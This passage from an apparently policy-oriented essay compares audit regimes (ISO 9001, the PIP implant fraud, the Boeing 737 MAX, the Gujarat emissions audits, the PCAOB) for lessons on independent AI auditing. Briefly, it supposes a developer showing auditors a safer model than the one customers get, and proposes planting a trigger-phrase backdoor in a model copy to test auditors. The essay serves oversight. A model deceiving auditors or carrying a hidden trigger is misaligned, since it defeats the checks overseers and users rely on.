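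The evidence on ISO 9001, the quality management standard, is more favourable. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies and found that adopters were much more likely to survive. An earlier version of the paper reports that surviving adopters' sales, employment and pay also grew faster than those of similar companies. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. Matching cannot rule out hidden differences between the companies, such as better managers. A company can also grow quickly while harming people outside it.

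Certification can also attract good applicants. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, found that American workplaces certified to OHSAS 18001, a safety standard, were safer than others, partly because the standard attracted workplaces that already had fewer injuries. Whether a management system certificate is a good sign may therefore depend on the industry. Nobody has yet done a comparable study of companies with ISO/IEC 42001 certificates.

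### Breast implants and an airliner

Average results can hide severe failures, such as the one at the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). PIP filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone it had declared. Its quality system had been certified by TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company and EU notified body that is separate from TÜV AUSTRIA. TÜV Rheinland's auditors visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, so staff could hide the industrial silicone. The auditors did not examine the business records or test the implants. One patient who sued argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud. French inspectors uncovered it in 2010, after surgeons had used PIP implants in hundreds of thousands of women.

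TÜV Rheinland was an officially approved outside body, but that helped little while PIP controlled what the auditors saw. An AI developer could similarly deceive auditors by giving them a model with stronger safeguards than the version customers use. EU law now requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits to medical device makers at least once every five years.

The Boeing 737 MAX was certified under a different arrangement, in which the manufacturer's staff did much of the regulator's work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets approved manufacturers use their own employees to check designs on its behalf. These employees answer to the FAA for this work, but the manufacturer pays their salaries. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false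 reading from one sensor.

In 2020, a US House committee published the results of a 2016 Boeing survey of the employees who did this work. Of those who replied, 39% perceived potential undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development, and it later admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA's pilot-training officials about the change.

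The FAA had delegated such work for decades while flying became much safer, so delegation does not always fail. It requires a regulator with enough expertise to notice when something important has changed, and protection for staff who give their employer bad news. Since 2020, the FAA has had the power to approve the individual employees a manufacturer picks for this work. AI regulators that rely on developers' own assessments also need that expertise and protection for staff, but they have fewer technical staff and less experience than the FAA had.

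### Which lessons carry over to AI?

Gujarat's system would suit audits of hiring tools. New York has many employers to share the cost, and an auditor can recalculate an impact ratio about as easily as an engineer can remeasure smoke. The city could charge employers a fixed fee, assign each an auditor at random, and have another firm redo a fifth of the calculations using the original applicant records. This would expose auditors who used invented scores or left out awkward data.

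Frontier models are harder, partly because there are so few developers. The Gujarat checks worked through repetition. An audit team could take on up to 15 plants a year, so a team that falsified one reading at each plant had a very high chance of at least one visit from the checkers:

1 − 0.80¹⁵ ≈ 96%.

If a firm audits two frontier developers a year and each audit has a 20% chance of being checked, the firm could falsify both and escape a check 64% of the time. An oversight body would have to repeat part of every audit to deter cheating as well as random checks do when firms perform many audits. This would be feasible because there would be so few audits to repeat.

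When there are few clients, each one is also worth a lot to the auditor. Reputation might help keep auditors honest, because everyone in a small market would hear about a botched audit. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation matters more in concentrated markets, but point out that recent American financial history does not suggest it is enough.

The lack of an agreed measurement is a bigger obstacle. The researchers could prove that auditors had lied by having another engineer measure the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same method. If one AI auditor finds a dangerous ability and another does not, the second may have been dishonest, less skilled or short of time. An auditor can also be lenient by narrowing the scope or reading the evidence generously, and repeating the test would not reveal that.

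AI systems change quickly, so audits go out of date, but this need not prevent checks on the auditor. In one respect, an AI auditor is easier to check than a plant auditor in Gujarat. There, the typical repeat measurement came ten days after the first, and by then the plant might have been burning different fuel. An AI developer can store an exact copy of the model and its settings, so a second team can test the same system months later.

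### Accreditation

An accreditor can refuse or withdraw its approval if an auditor is not competent or impartial enough. There is reasonable evidence that such scrutiny improves competence. Raji and colleagues report that food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed about how to apply the rules 60% of the time, and that in a randomised trial, training and peer review made them more accurate and consistent. Evidence on compulsory licensing is mixed, with several studies finding that stricter licensing of accountants made no meaningful difference to quality.

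The evidence that accreditation makes auditors honest is weak. Gujarat's regulator had approved the auditors who falsified readings, and PIP's certifier had official approval too. Accreditation also costs money and takes time, which could keep small nonprofits out of a field that already has too few auditors.

Accredited firms naturally see more merit in accreditation. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) criticises the White House accord for calling for independent assessments without defining who may conduct them, what independence requires or how assessors should handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai's article discloses that she runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. The firm would gain business if the accord required accredited assessors. It has also certified Anthropic, which signed the accord.

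The criticism is nevertheless right, and anyone can check it against the companies' published commitments. Desai's proposals include minimum qualifications, open methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of assessors' work. These would make poor audits easier to recognise, but developers would still choose and pay their assessors, as Schellman's clients do.

### Public registries

California's registry will list auditors, but a registry of audits would be more useful because it would show who examined which company, what they covered and what they found. Readers could then notice an auditor that had never reported a serious problem, or a company that changed auditors after a bad report. Raji and colleagues propose publishing summaries of audits and giving fuller reports to people with a good reason to see them. They also cite a study in which financial auditors with public recognition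 for accuracy were more accurate than others, especially when they had a conflict of interest.

Running a database is cheap compared with running audits. The larger drawback is that companies and auditors will write more cautiously if they know that rivals and lawyers will read their reports. Published ratings can also mislead. Raji and colleagues describe how restaurant hygiene grades in ten American jurisdictions were inflated and inconsistent, and drew inspectors away from more serious hazards. A registry helps readers only if its reports are comparable, and reports on frontier models are not yet comparable.

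### An auditor of auditors

After Enron, the United States set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The board reviews the firms' work on particular audits and can punish the firms. Raji and colleagues want a similar board for AI, with powers to set standards for auditors, discipline them and stop them selling other services to the companies they audit.

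The evidence for inspecting auditors is better than for accreditation alone. Auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect did better work than those it could not inspect, who mostly audited foreign companies. Its inspections also led some of the weaker auditors to leave the market. The PCAOB encourages firms to fix problems by not publishing certain criticisms if the firm addresses them within 12 months.

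A board overseeing AI auditors would need people skilled enough to audit frontier models themselves, and hiring them would leave fewer experts to conduct audits. The main objection is that the PCAOB judges auditors against detailed standards, which AI lacks. Without them, an inspector could say that an AI auditor did little work, but might struggle to show that the work was wrong.

The board could partly get around this difficulty by secretly planting a fault and seeing whether the auditor reports it, a theoretical proposal that Duflo and colleagues mention. This is hard to do with a factory's emissions, but engineers could train a copy of a model to behave badly in response to a rare phrase, then give it to auditors as an ordinary test version. An auditor who missed the fault would not necessarily be dishonest, but the board would learn how far it could rely on that auditor's all-clear.

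### Pooled funding and assigned auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) comes closest to what worked in Gujarat. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit AI auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in and assign an auditor to each audit, so auditors would no longer gain future work by pleasing developers. The memo overstates its case when it claims that AI safety claims rely "entirely" on developers' own evaluations and the outsiders they select. That is true of most commercial audits, but government institutes test models too.

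The cost would be small compared with what developers spend on models. If audits at Brundage and colleagues' second assurance level cost $1 million each, auditing six developers every year would cost $6 million, and partly repeating each audit might add a million or two. But assigned auditors would need time to learn how each company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in complicated fields such as finance, and the same would make sense for frontier AI.

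The weak point of a voluntary clearinghouse is that a developer expecting bad findings could stay out, or leave after the first report. In Gujarat, the regulator assigned each plant its auditor, and plants could not leave the scheme for a friendlier auditor. Requiring developers to use the clearinghouse to comply with a compulsory audit law, such as the one in Illinois, would close this gap.

Giving a public body the choice of auditor also gives it the opportunity for favouritism. The Federation of American Scientists itself warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence. Drawing auditors at random from the list of qualified ones would leave officials less room to favour or punish a company, as long as they could not easily manipulate the list.

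### Cooling-off periods

An auditor who hopes to work for a developer later has a reason to be lenient with it now. A cooling-off period bars the move for a time. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an accounting firm generally cannot audit a listed company if one of the company's top finance executives worked on its audit for that firm within the past year.

Most of the evidence for this remedy concerns familiarity, such as the finding that suppliers' inspectors went easier on firms they knew. Raji and colleagues also cite a study in which credit-rating teams were less accurate when they dealt directly with clients. A related remedy, forcing auditors to rotate between clients, has had mixed results. A new audit partner may see the client afresh but lacks what the old one had learned. Gujarat limited each audit firm to three years at a plant, but the false reports continued.

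Much of the expertise in AI sits in a few companies, and people move between them and the outside evaluators. A two-year ban on such moves might deter good researchers from ever becoming auditors. A narrower rule would lose fewer people. It could bar individuals from auditing a company they had recently left or were negotiating to join, and require them to disclose any shares they held in it.

### Liability for careless work

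Certifiers can write their contracts so that nobody can hold them responsible for what they certify. TRUSTe's terms prohibited users from relying on its certifications, even though the seal was meant to be relied on. Edelman suggests making certifiers liable when they fall below a reasonable standard of care.

In an invented example, a careful examination costs a certifier $10,000 more than a careless one, and carelessness adds a 1-in-500 chance of a $10 million court judgment. The expected cost of carelessness is $20,000, so the certifier saves money by being careful. But if it has only $1 million in assets and insurance, that is the most it can lose, so the expected cost falls to $2,000 and carelessness becomes the less expensive choice. Liability could therefore work reasonably well for hiring tools, but much less well for catastrophes whose damages would far exceed any auditor's assets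 and insurance.

Courts can also take years to decide how careful a certifier must be. In a case about PIP's implants, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, though they had to act on evidence that a device might break the rules. In 2021, more than a decade after the fraud came to light, a Paris appeal court found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

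The main objection to making auditors legally liable is that auditors who fear liability say less. Several auditors of online platforms gave no opinion on the most contested duties, probably in part because they feared legal trouble. Small nonprofits might also be unable to buy insurance, which would leave the work to large accounting firms.

### Safe harbours for uninvited testers

Researchers who test a product without permission have no client to please, which is one reason *Gender Shades* was so credible. But they risk retaliation. Raji and colleagues report that New York University researchers studying Facebook's advertising received a cease-and-desist letter, that Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action, and that Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, subpoenaed watchdog groups.

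A safe harbour is a promise or a law that protects researchers from lawsuits and account bans if they follow certain rules, such as protecting users' data and giving the company time to repair a dangerous flaw. In 2022, the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research, but its policy does not stop companies from suing. There is plenty of evidence that uninvited tests find faults, but little on how many more researchers would run them if they had legal protection.

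Companies worry that criminals will pose as researchers. A developer that sees someone trying hundreds of ways to get instructions for a weapon cannot easily tell whether that person is a researcher or a criminal. Registering researchers in advance would help, provided the developer doesn't decide alone who may register. Raji and colleagues would open registration to journalists, law firms and public interest groups as well as academics, because academics tend to favour questions that are new enough to publish.

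Legal protection doesn't give auditors access, and Raji and colleagues consider the lack of access the most serious weakness in AI auditing. NIST tests facial recognition through an interface that protects the companies' models, and frontier developers could offer approved outsiders something similar. The outsiders would still need funding, and if the developers provided it, the original conflict of interest would return.
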